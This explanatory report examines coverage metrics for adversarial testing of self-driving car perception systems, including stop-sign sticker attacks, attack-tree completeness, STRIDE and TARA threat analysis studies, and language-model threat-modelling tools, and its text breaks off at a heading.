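# Coverage metrics for adversarial testing of perception systems

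## What would it mean to have covered the attack space?

A coverage metric measures what share of a defined set of items a group of tests has exercised. Programmers have used such metrics for decades, mostly to measure what share of a program's lines run during testing. Adversarial testing, in which the tester plays an attacker and tries to make a system fail, has borrowed the idea. Testers who attack a system in many ways and find few weaknesses would like to report that they covered the possible attacks and that few weaknesses remain. Ordinary coverage supports only the first claim.

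### Perception systems and the attacks on them

A perception system consists of the sensors and models that turn raw signals into detected objects, signs, lanes and distances. In a self-driving car the sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The models are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that developers fit to labelled examples. Other software uses their output to locate the car, predict where other road users will go and plan a path.

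An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives the usual formal version. A classifier C assigns a label to an image x whose true label is y, and the attacker looks for another image x′, as close to x as possible, for which C(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Closeness can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, or as the straight-line distance between the two images, with each written as a list of pixel values.

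A physical attack makes perception err by deliberately changing an object, the light or a sensor signal, rather than by editing pixels directly. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, and the attacks fall into a few broad classes. Altered objects are the most common. A patterned surface makes a detector miss a car or a sign, or an oddly shaped object on the road escapes a lidar model. Light can have similar effects, either as an image projected onto a surface or as a beam into the camera that leaves flares, stripes or false spots in the picture. Spoofed signals add false readings to lidar or radar, so that the car registers an obstacle on an empty road. About 63% of the attacks in the review changed the driving environment and about 28% interfered with a sensor.

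### A stop sign and a stated attacker

The attack space is the set of all attacks that an adversary with given abilities could make against a given system. The threat model describes those abilities by setting out the adversary's goals, knowledge, access and limits.

Suppose an attacker wants a car to reach a junction without its camera system recognising the stop sign. He may put stickers on the face of the sign, but he cannot touch the car or its software, and a human driver must still be able to read the sign. He does not know the parameters or architecture of the car's model, but he can study publicly available sign-recognition models, find stickers that defeat those, and hope they also defeat the car's. Each of these conditions shapes the attack space, which would be different if the attacker had a projector or a copy of the car's model.

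*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models in a setting close to this one, apart from the condition about the human driver. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign type, attack method, publicly available model and car. That is a success rate of 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that first described the attacks. The two successes also matter, because some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars.

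Part of the explanation is that many of these cars keep a detected sign on record until they have passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment when the camera might detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments, and a sticker has a 90% chance of defeating the model at each one, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is then 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A tester therefore has to decide whether a failure means that the model missed the sign in one image or that the car never registered it. When Shen and colleagues did their review, only about a quarter of the works included system-level evaluation, which tests the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

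### What a coverage criterion is

Ammann and Offutt's standard textbook, *Introduction to Software Testing*, defines a coverage criterion as a rule or collection of rules that impose test requirements on a test set. A test requirement is a specific item that at least one test must exercise. The coverage level is the fraction of requirements that the tests satisfy.

*Criteria-based Test Design*, a set of university lecture slides by Johnson-Matthews, illustrates coverage criteria with a bag of jelly beans in six flavours and four colours. One criterion requires tasting every flavour, and another requires tasting every colour. A taster who eats one lemon bean, two pistachio, one pear and three tangerine has covered four of the six flavours, or 67%. The same beans cover all four colours, or 100%, because lemon shares yellow with apricot, and tangerine shares orange with cantaloupe. A report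 of "100% coverage" therefore means little until the reader knows which list was used, and here the shorter list makes the testing look more thorough.

Testers usually expect a coverage metric to have some basic properties. Adding a test should never lower the score, since a new test cannot undo what an earlier one exercised, and the order of the tests should not matter. The score should also have a known maximum, so that testers can read it as a percentage and know when to stop. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, treat all of these properties as essential and criticise a prominent neural coverage criterion, in which the items to be covered are internal states of a neural network, for lacking them.

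An older literature turned such demands into axioms. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) sets out one version, in which an empty test set scores 0, a test set with every possible input scores 1, and a larger set never scores less than a smaller one that it contains. It adds a law of diminishing returns, under which a given batch of further tests can add less to the score the more the program has already been tested. None of these axioms depends on whether the program gave the right answers, because a program can pass a test set that meets the criterion and then fail one more test. If correct answers counted toward the score, that extra test would lower it, violating the axiom that a larger set never scores less.

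### From a percentage to a claim about weaknesses

Drawing conclusions about remaining weaknesses from a coverage figure requires a defined set of items, a rule for counting an item as covered, and a reason to believe that a covered item has no undetected weakness.

Even for the stop sign, the items are awkward to define. If a tester divides the face of the sign into a grid of 20 by 20 positions and allows 16 colours and 10 angles for a small square sticker, one sticker gives 64,000 items and two give about two billion, before anyone varies the distance, the weather or the time of day. Each grid cell also covers a continuous range of real positions. So the tester merges items, judging each time that the merged cases behave alike.

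The list also goes out of date. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes flickering light that puts stripes in the camera's image but looks normal to people, and reflective patches that cause misreadings only at night. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) reports an attack in near-infrared light, which people cannot see, with content that the attacker can change remotely. The attack had high success rates in tests on two traffic signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. A team that had tested every item on a list of visible stickers and projections would still have 100% coverage after this report unless somebody added the new attack, because the maximum applies only to the list.

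A counting rule is easier to state, but the choice of rule matters. A sticker might count as covered after one photograph at 20 metres, or the rule might require a full approach to the junction in a real car. The full approach is far more expensive but, given how commercial cars store signs, gives better evidence of whether the car would stop.

The hardest thing to supply is a reason to believe that a covered item is safe. Even in ordinary code, 100% coverage doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a program calculates how hard a car must brake by squaring its speed and dividing by twice the distance to the stop line. A single test with a speed of 20 metres per second and a distance of 40 metres correctly gives 5 metres per second squared. That test executes every statement, takes every branch and follows the program's only path. But the same calculation divides by zero when the car is standing at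 the stop line, because the distance is then zero, a value the test didn't try.

*Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) gives a related case. Tests may reach full statement coverage by running every instruction inside an "if" block, without ever testing what happens when the condition is false. According to the guidelines, low coverage is a sign of inadequate testing, but very high code coverage "guarantees little".

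In the mid-1970s Goodenough and Gerhart, whose work Zhu and colleagues survey, wanted a criterion such that any program passing a test set that met it would be free of errors. They required that all test sets meeting the criterion agree on whether the program passes, and that for every error, at least one of those test sets could reveal it. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets both requirements, and they looked for workable approximations instead.

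The difficulty is greater for perception because adversarial examples are direct evidence against the assumption that models treat neighbouring inputs alike. An item such as "sticker at the lower left, 20 metres, daylight" covers countless printed patterns. If the model reads the sign correctly with a plain grey sticker there, that is some evidence of how it will handle other plain stickers, but rather little evidence of how it will handle a pattern that an attacker has optimised.

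### Three meanings of "rare"

The claim that remaining vulnerabilities are rare may mean that a random test is unlikely to hit one, that there are few of them, or that an attacker would have to search hard to find one. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

Suppose that one sticker configuration in a million hides a stop sign from the classifier, and that a tester picks configurations at random. She will need a million tests on average to see a failure. After a million clean tests she can put a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, but only for configurations picked the same way. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input from how likely a random perturbation is to change the output. Zhang and colleagues express the latter as the probability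 that a perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution fails to fool the classifier, but an attacker need not draw from that distribution. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also distinguishes between having found no adversarial example so far and none existing. This matters for test reports because the first is a weaker claim, and someone could still find an adversarial example later.

How much faster can a searching attacker be? Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offer a way to calculate it for small changes to pixels. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. For a linear model, whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

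d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Their example uses small colour images of 3,072 pixel values each and σ = 0.1, so that a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of about 5.54 from the original. With an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only about 0.23 away. Put one in a million into the same formula and the distance is about 0.48. The failures have become ten thousand times less probable, and the nearest one has moved only about twice as far off. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size alters each pixel value by less than 1% of its range.

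Random noise nearly always misses the error because it spreads its changes over thousands of directions, very few of which lead near the boundary. An attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how the model's error changes when that pixel changes. For a linear model the gradient points straight at the boundary, so a single calculation replaces the million random tests. Neural networks are not linear, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Ford and colleagues found that this search succeeded on several image classifiers at distances close to the linear prediction. For models in general, they give only a weaker guarantee: if the error rate in noise is at least μ, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. That bound applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image, and it doesn't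 show how to find the error.

The clearest experiment uses an artificial problem. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a gradient search restricted to the spheres, and so to legitimate inputs, did find errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network looked close to perfect under random testing even though almost every input had an error nearby.

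The same study shows that a network can fail in many ways even when failures are improbable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose behaviour they could read off from 500 coefficients, each of which must fall within a known range for the network to be free of errors. After training on a million points, it too made no mistakes on 20 million random ones. But more than half of its coefficients were outside the range, and each of those gives the network a separate direction in which it fails. A system with few faults can also fail often. For example, a camera system whose only fault is missing red signs against a low sun may fail every clear evening.

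How much these meanings differ depends on the system and the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors by search in fewer than 100 dimensions, and their simpler network became perfect with unlimited training data. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found adversarial errors almost everywhere in a controlled image problem, but 90% of them disappeared when they restricted the search to images of the kind that the problem itself produces. The attacker who puts stickers on the stop sign controls only part of the picture, which limits the search, but a printed pattern still has thousands of adjustable values and need not resemble anything in the training data.

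The attacker also lacks the gradients of the car's own model and has to use another model's instead. Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial systems suggest that this makes an attack much less likely to work on a given car. The tests don't measure how much searching a successful attack would take, because they used published attacks rather than an adversary who keeps adjusting the stickers until the car fails to stop.

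## Can an attack tree or threat analysis be shown to be complete?

Testers who replay published attacks learn how a system responds to those attacks and little about any others. An analyst can instead start with what the attacker wants and work down to the ways of getting it. Attack trees and threat analysis are the usual methods for this, and both produce a list for testers to work through. The list supports a claim about remaining weaknesses only if it contains every attack available to the attacker, or if somebody knows roughly how many are missing. Researchers have studied completeness by proving theorems about attack trees and by counting the threats that analysts overlook.

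### How an attack tree works

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal (the root) into sub-goals, and splits those again until only concrete steps (the leaves) remain. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (Nishihara, Souma and colleagues, 2022), the security expert Bruce Schneier introduced the idea, and many variants have followed. An OR node requires the attacker to achieve only one of the sub-goals below it, an AND node requires all of them, and a sequential AND node requires all of them in a given order.

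Mauw and Oostdijk later gave the trees an exact meaning. A tree represents a set of scenarios, and each scenario is a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal. An OR node has all the scenarios of its children, while an AND node takes one scenario from each child and combines them.

Take the attacker from the stop-sign example, and suppose that he may now also carry lamps and a projector and leave objects at the roadside. He still can't touch the car. A small tree for him might look like this:

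- Goal: the car reaches the junction without registering the stop sign (any one of A to E)
  - A. Put an optimised sticker on the sign (all three steps, in order)
    - 1: find a pattern that defeats publicly available models
    - 2: print it
    - 3: fix it to the sign so that drivers can still read the sign
  - B. Cover part of the sign with simple material (any one)
    - 4: plain patches
    - 5: reflective patches that act at night
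    - 6: tinted film
  - C. Project an image onto the sign (any one)
    - 7: in visible light
    - 8: in near-infrared light
  - D. Disturb the camera's picture with a lamp (any one)
    - 9: a steady beam into the lens
    - 10: a flicker that leaves stripes in the picture
  - E. Change the surroundings (any one)
    - 11: an object that hides part of the sign
    - 12: a patterned object beside the sign

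The tree has 12 leaves but ten scenarios, because the three sticker steps together make up one scenario and each of the other nine leaves is a scenario by itself.

Analysts also use trees for calculation, giving each leaf a value, such as a cost, a time or a probability, and working upwards. Suppose that finding the sticker pattern takes 40 hours, printing it takes two and attaching it takes one. Branch A then takes 43 hours, since an AND node adds up the times. If plain patches take two hours and everything else takes longer, the root gets a value of two hours, since an OR node takes the smallest. That figure estimates the effort the easiest attack needs, which is the third meaning of "rare" set out above.

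### From an asset to a risk value

ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, defines a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig et al., 2022) explains the steps of TARA, which a carmaker might apply to the stop sign as follows.

The analyst first defines the item under analysis, which here is the function that recognises signs and passes them to the planning software, together with its boundaries and connections. She then identifies the assets, which are things that are valuable to the people involved and worth attacking, such as correct sign readings. A damage scenario describes the effect of compromising an asset, such as the car entering the junction without stopping. The analyst rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy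 impact of each scenario from negligible to severe, and in this case the safety impact is severe.

Next she describes a threat scenario, a general account of how someone could compromise the asset, for example by altering the sign so that the camera system misses it. An attack path lists the attacker's successive actions in that scenario, like leaves 1 to 3. The feasibility rating estimates how easily an attacker could carry out the whole path. A matrix combines feasibility with impact to give a risk value, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

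One way to rate feasibility uses four measurements from CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The sticker attack requires the attacker to stand at the sign, but it needs no access rights or help from a user. Its success depends mostly on other factors, such as how many patterns the attacker has to try and whether a pattern tuned on a public model also works against this car. These factors all have to be included in the complexity measurement.

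TARA gives the analyst an ordered set of steps and a record of her reasoning, but none of the steps checks whether she has thought of every threat scenario.

### The share of leaves tested

An obvious coverage metric for a tree is the share of its leaves that testers have tried. If they have tried all the leaves above except the near-infrared image, the flicker and the patterned object, coverage is nine of 12, or 75%.

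A colleague then splits the "plain patches" leaf into five, for patches at the top, bottom, left, right and centre of the sign. The testers had tried only the centre. They have now tested nine of 16 leaves, so the metric falls to 56%, although the car, the attacker and the tests have not changed. Someone could instead merge the original tree's two kinds of projected image into one leaf and count it as tested, which would raise the metric from nine of 12 to nine of 11, or 82%.

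The percentage therefore depends on how finely the analyst has split the tree, and careful analysis lowers it. The splitting also has no natural stopping point.

Counting scenarios instead of leaves doesn't remove the difficulty, and it adds another, since testing each step of an attack is different from testing the whole attack. If the testers drove a car past a sign with the printed sticker on it, they have tested seven of the ten scenarios. If they tested each sticker step separately, by trying the pattern on a public model, printing it and checking whether it stays on the sign, they have tested all three leaves but not the scenario, so the count is six of ten. The difference matters in practice because Wang and colleagues found that most stickers designed to defeat public models failed on commercial cars.

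The scenarios also omit combinations. A few small patches and a weak beam into the lens might each be harmless alone but hide the sign together. An OR node doesn't produce that scenario, so the analyst has to think of it and add an AND node. Nine single-leaf attacks already give 36 possible pairs.

### When a tree matches a model of the system

An attack tree can be complete in an exact sense if there is a precise description of the system to compare it with. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, use a model that lists the system's possible states and the moves between them. Their example is a building with a safe in the inner room, two locked doors, a window and a camera. Eight variables record the state, including where the burglar is, which keys he holds, which doors are locked and whether the camera is on. An attack is a path from a state in which he is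 outside without keys to one in which he is in the inner room and the camera hasn't detected him.

In place of a short text label, every node of the tree has a condition that must hold where the path starts and one that must hold where it ends. This makes it possible to compute two sets for each node. Call G the set of all paths in the model that achieve the node's goal, and R the set of paths that its children describe when combined by OR, AND or sequential AND. Audinot and colleagues define four properties:

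| Property | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | R and G share at least one path | The children describe at least one real way to reach the goal |
| Under-Match | R is contained in G | Everything the children describe reaches the goal, but some ways may be missing |
| Over-Match | G is contained in R | No way of reaching the goal is missing, but some described paths may fail |
| Match | R equals G | The children describe exactly the ways of reaching the goal |

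Audinot and colleagues show how a tree can miss an attack by adding a roof window to the inner room. The tree has two branches, one through the ordinary window and one through the doors, and both require the roof window to be closed. Neither branch describes the route of a burglar who reaches the safe undetected through an open roof window. The root has the Under-Match property but not Over-Match.

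The distinction affects what analysts can conclude from the values they calculate. If every scenario in the stop-sign tree is a real attack, an attacker needs at most two hours, but the tree may omit a quicker attack. A defender can claim that no attack takes less than two hours only if Over-Match holds at every node. For a similar reason, Audinot and colleagues recommend Over-Match for designing countermeasures, but consider Under-Match enough for finding a vulnerability.

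Trees drawn by hand are expected to have Match only rarely, because experts seldom know the whole system and often reuse trees from similar ones. Experts usually start from a few example attacks, so their trees have Meet. For OR and sequential nodes, a computer can check all four properties in time that grows moderately with the size of the model. For AND nodes, no known method checks Under-Match quickly in every case, although real instances may be easier than the worst ones.

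Kammüller (2018), in *Attack Trees in Isabelle*, proved a related result with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He calls a tree valid if its steps follow moves that the model permits and connect the start to the goal. His correctness theorem shows that if a valid tree exists, an attacker can reach the goal in the model. His completeness theorem shows that a valid tree for a goal exists if the set of starting states is finite and not empty and the attacker can reach the goal from every one of them.

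The completeness theorem shows that attack tree notation can express any reachable goal. It doesn't show that a given tree contains every attack, because a tree with a single working route from each starting state already satisfies it. To check a particular tree for gaps, an analyst needs a property like Over-Match.

### Why perception is hard to model

Both results concern a model that somebody has already built. The tree counted as missing the roof window only after Audinot and colleagues had added the window to the model. If the analyst leaves the window out of both the tree and the model, a program that compares the two will report a match. The same would happen if both the tree and a model of the stop sign left out near-infrared light.

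Buildings are fairly easy to model because a door is either locked or unlocked. The eight variables in the example allow at most 384 states. For the stop sign, the state has to include whatever determines the camera's picture and the network's response to it. Even for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values and 256 levels per value, the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The number of states is still finite, so the theorems apply in principle, but no one could list them all.

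Size is one obstacle. Another is that the model needs rules for which pictures can arise, and these depend on how ink reflects light, the sun's angle, the camera's exposure and how the picture changes as the car approaches. The model must also contain the moves that lead to failure. To include a move from "this sticker is on the sign" to "the car misses the sign", an analyst must already know that the network fails on that sticker, which is what the testers were trying to find out.

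The usual remedy is to group similar states and treat each group as a single state. That works only if the system behaves alike throughout the group, which a neural network often doesn't, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of adversarial examples. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, describe the internal representations of such networks as complex and non-transparent, and say that vulnerability to adversarial inputs may come from the networks' structure and not simply from poor training. An engineer can see from a floor plan that a locked door stops a burglar without a key, but nobody has a comparable plan showing which textures stop a network from recognising a sign.

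Nishihara and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a full model of states. The analyst labels each node with the attack's effect, then compares the combined effects of the children with that of the parent. Their case study is a vehicle network, where effects such as obtaining a password are easy to write down. For a sticker on a sign, the effect would be something like "the network's confidence in the sign drops far enough for long enough", and an analyst would need experiments to establish that.

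### How many threats do analysts miss?

Completeness can't be proved for most real systems, so the next best evidence comes from asking people to analyse a system and counting the threats they miss. Most such experiments use STRIDE, a technique from Microsoft named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (when someone can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, looks up which kinds of threat apply to each element, and works through a catalogue of 12 small threat trees to find concrete cases.

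In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students who applied STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams with a total of 41 students analysed all or part of a version without security controls. They had lectures on the method, a supervised session and about ten days to finish. Two security experts then marked the reports.

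On average a team found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with authentication and authorisation controls. Precision was 0.76, recall 0.31 and productivity 0.5 threats per hour. These teams again missed most of the threats on average, although four teams are too few for firm conclusions.

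Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues suspected that the students had no idea how much they had missed. This is perhaps the most worrying part for anyone who wants to use a threat analysis to measure coverage.

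Another problem is that the experts used Microsoft's catalogue to decide which threats a team had missed. They counted every leaf that applied to the system but had no example in the team's report. A reported threat also had to relate to a leaf to count as correct, so a real threat outside the catalogue would have counted as an error if a team reported it, and would not have counted as missed if the team left it out. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures how well the students used a list they had in front of them, not how much the list omits.

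Later experiments compared two versions of the technique, one in which the analyst examines each element of the diagram separately and one in which she examines interactions between elements. Tuma and Scandariato (2018, *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*) ran the original comparison with 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022, *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*) repeated it with 45 students, most of whom worked in pairs and spent about two hours analyzing a home monitoring system.

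| Experiment | Version | Precision | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato, 110 students | Element by element | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, 110 students | By interaction | 0.58 | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, 45 students | Element by element | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, 45 students | By interaction | 0.43 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the versions in these two respects. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the versions were statistically equivalent and couldn't show that either. The original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall. Precision was lower in the replication partly because of strict marking, which counted a threat without a description or a stated assumption as wrong. The replication also had smaller teams and gave them about half the time. The experiments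 therefore don't settle which version leaves fewer gaps. Precision can't stand in for recall, because a team that reports only three threats, all correct, has perfect precision however many it missed.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used known weaknesses instead of the experts' list. They chose two applications made deliberately vulnerable for training, one with seven known vulnerabilities in their scoring set and one with 63. They gave descriptions and diagrams of the applications, but not the lists of vulnerabilities, to Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which works from fixed rules, and to ThreMoLIA, which their own team had built on the language model GPT-5.

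In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities (93%), while Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). ThreMoLIA's coverage depended on how the team used the language model. On the larger application, three set-ups with different amounts of documentation covered 46, 54 and 52 of 63 vulnerabilities, and a merger of two of them covered 58. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in that application's AI customer-support feature, which illustrates how a fixed list can miss vulnerabilities in a new kind of system.

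These figures depend on an expert's judgement, which may be generous. The expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or a condition that made it possible. The count doesn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool that produces very long lists has an advantage. The applications might also have been in GPT-5's training data, although Adamov and colleagues renamed both to reduce that risk. The design avoids one weakness of the student experiments, because the applications do contain the defects on the list, but it can't count defects that the programmers introduced by accident and nobody has found.

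### What carries over to perception

None of these experiments involved a perception system, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to one. A carmaker's security team has more experience and time than master's students, but it also has a harder system to analyze and, for perception, a less settled catalogue of threats.

The pattern behind the numbers does seem likely to carry over to perception systems. The student teams missed many threats without noticing, even though they had a checklist. Microsoft's tool missed a whole group of vulnerabilities for which it seems to have had no rules. There is no obvious reason why either problem would be milder for attacks that use stickers or lamps. STRIDE was also designed for software, where attackers mostly exploit accounts, messages and stored data. An analyst can classify a sticker on a stop sign as tampering, but she won't find that attack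 by following the usual trees for tampering with data flows.

A web vulnerability is also better defined than a weakness in perception. If an analyst writes that an attacker could inject commands into a particular database query, a programmer knows where to look and can often fix the flaw for every such input at once. A statement that an attacker could put a misleading sticker on a sign covers countless possible attacks, most of which don't work. Under the scoring rule that Adamov and colleagues used, one such sentence might cover every sticker weakness in the car. A high score would then be easy to get and would be a poor guide to how many weaknesses remain.

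### What automated analysis recovers

Carmakers have to repeat a threat analysis whenever components or software change, so they have a strong incentive to automate it. DefenseWeaver, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe in their 2026 security conference paper *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, uses language models to build attack trees for vehicle components. It takes a description of the hardware, software and connections, extracts the routes from an entry point to a target, and cuts them into short segments. One language model then proposes attacks for each segment, another assembles these into a tree, and another rates the risk.

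In four automotive projects, the system led to 11 attack paths that penetration testers confirmed by carrying out the attacks. The manufacturers and suppliers then fixed the flaws. Yang and colleagues also report that the system did better than human experts in six comparisons, especially at suggesting new attacks. These are the developers' own results, but the confirmed attacks are good evidence that at least part of the output is real. The results support something close to Meet, as defined above, but not Over-Match, because the number of attack paths the system missed in those projects is unknown.

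Users of DefenseWeaver also have to supply the threat scenarios, including the entry points. For a component on the car's internal network, the entry points are mostly sockets, buses and radio links, which appear in the engineering documents. The face of a stop sign doesn't appear there, so an analyst who hadn't thought of it would get no attack tree for it.

*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads a program's source code and generates attack trees. It generated an average of 240 attack steps for each of seven cloud applications. It also matches each step to a technique in a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, such as MITRE ATT&CK. A panel of language models rated the quality of the threats, trees and suggested defences at between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but accepted only 29% of the catalogue matches as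 defensible.

That last figure shows a risk in using coverage metrics. A team could easily report the share of a catalogue's techniques that its trees include, and the number would look precise, but it would be nearly worthless if seven in ten of the matches were wrong. Leo and colleagues traced the problem to the component that compares texts, and a single request to the same language model raised the share of correct matches to 63%. They don't claim that the trees are formally sound, and they expect an expert to review them. Their scores measure the quality of what the system produced, not how much it left out.

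Smaller language models do poorly even on a simpler task. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, gave eight of them descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. Larger models generally did better, but models trained on security or telecommunications texts did not consistently do so. The researchers judged none of the models reliable enough for threat modelling. The models labelled threats that had already been found, so the experiment doesn't measure how many they would find themselves. The results are also weak evidence about the larger commercial models that the other tools use.

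### A joint analysis for driving perception

Pavlitska and colleagues come closest to a threat analysis designed for perception. They combine TARA with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which engineers use under the functional safety standard ISO 26262 to study harm from malfunctions. They analyze a neural network that interprets camera images in a highly automated car. They start from five known limitations of such networks rather than from hardware components, and ask how each limitation could cause an accident and how an attacker could exploit it.

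The limitations are poor generalisation to unfamiliar situations, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs such as floating pedestrians, and lack of robustness to small or deliberate changes. These limitations lead to threats that a checklist for ordinary software would probably miss. For example, an attacker could flicker lights to slow the network down, place an unfamiliar kind of object in front of the car, or put a sticker on a vehicle so that the network reports the road as empty. An analyst drawing the stop-sign tree could take the flickering lights from this list and ask what a half-second delay would do at a junction.

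Combining HARA and TARA also separates how often a dangerous situation arises from how easily an attacker could create it, which a single risk score can blur. HARA rates how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether a driver could still prevent it. TARA rates the impact and feasibility of an attack. A dangerous picture that almost never arises in ordinary driving can get a low exposure rating in HARA and still be easy for an attacker to arrange. Exposure and feasibility correspond roughly to "improbable" and "costly to find", two of the meanings of "rare", and a safety team that used only the exposure rating would underestimate the attacker.

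The ratings are weak evidence. Pavlitska and colleagues assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts, and they acknowledge this as the main limitation. They rated the sticker on the vehicle as high impact and medium feasibility, and therefore high risk, but they didn't test one. The analysis covers only cameras. They chose to highlight areas of high risk instead of listing every threat, and their table of threats has only ten entries.

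## How much of the known attack space have tests reached?

An analyst who can't derive a complete list of attacks from an attack tree can instead use a list of published attacks on perception systems. Somebody has carried out each of these attacks, at least in a laboratory or on a computer. The list gives two coverage figures that are easy to confuse. The first is the share of conceivable kinds of attack that researchers have studied, which literature reviews help to estimate. The second is the share of published attacks that a test team has tried on its own car.

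### From a taxonomy to a grid

A taxonomy sorts attacks along several dimensions, such as the sensor under attack, the perception task that fails, the class of attack and the test setting. If every dimension has a fixed set of values, each combination of values forms one cell of a grid. A cell counts as covered when it contains at least one published attack.

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 papers from 2019 to 2025, and its categories can form such a grid. It distinguishes attacks on cameras, lidar, radar and multi-sensor fusion, which combines the readings of several sensors. It names nine targets in the driving software, including sign recognition, lane detection and processing time. Its six classes of attack are optimised patterns, specially designed objects, ordinary objects placed to mislead, poisoned training data, false signals, and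 denial of service, which overloads a sensor or slows the software. The tests took place in simulation, on recorded data or in the real world. Together, these categories give 4 × 9 × 6 × 3 = 648 cells.

For traffic sign recognition, four kinds of perception and six classes of attack give 24 cells, ignoring the test setting. Khan and colleagues list four papers here, all about cameras. One used an optimised pattern, one a designed object, and two a laser. They fill three cells, so coverage is 12.5%. An analyst who decides that lidar and radar don't matter for reading signs could drop those rows, which would raise coverage to 25%. Leaving out fusion as well would raise it to 50%, without any new tests.

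The empty cells are also hard to interpret. One of them is for ordinary objects that interfere with a camera's view of a sign. This attack clearly works, since anyone can hide a sign with a branch, but researchers may not have thought it worth a paper. Other cells may be empty because the attack is impossible, because nobody has tried it, or because somebody tried it, failed and didn't publish. Khan and colleagues call such gaps "negative space". They found hardly any work connecting radar attacks to lane detection failures, and caution that a gap doesn't mean an attack is impossible.

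A coverage grid would show a cell as covered even if the only experiment in it were weak. To show that fusion is vulnerable, Khan and colleagues pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded camera images and added matching points to the lidar data, so that both sensors appeared to register the same person. They were simulating an attack with two kinds of laser, but they didn't build the lasers, and they say that their simulation leaves out the infrared-blocking filters in car cameras and the precise timing that lidar spoofing needs. The experiment tests how fusion software handles consistent false data, but it gives much less evidence that an attacker at the roadside could produce such data.

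### What the reviews counted

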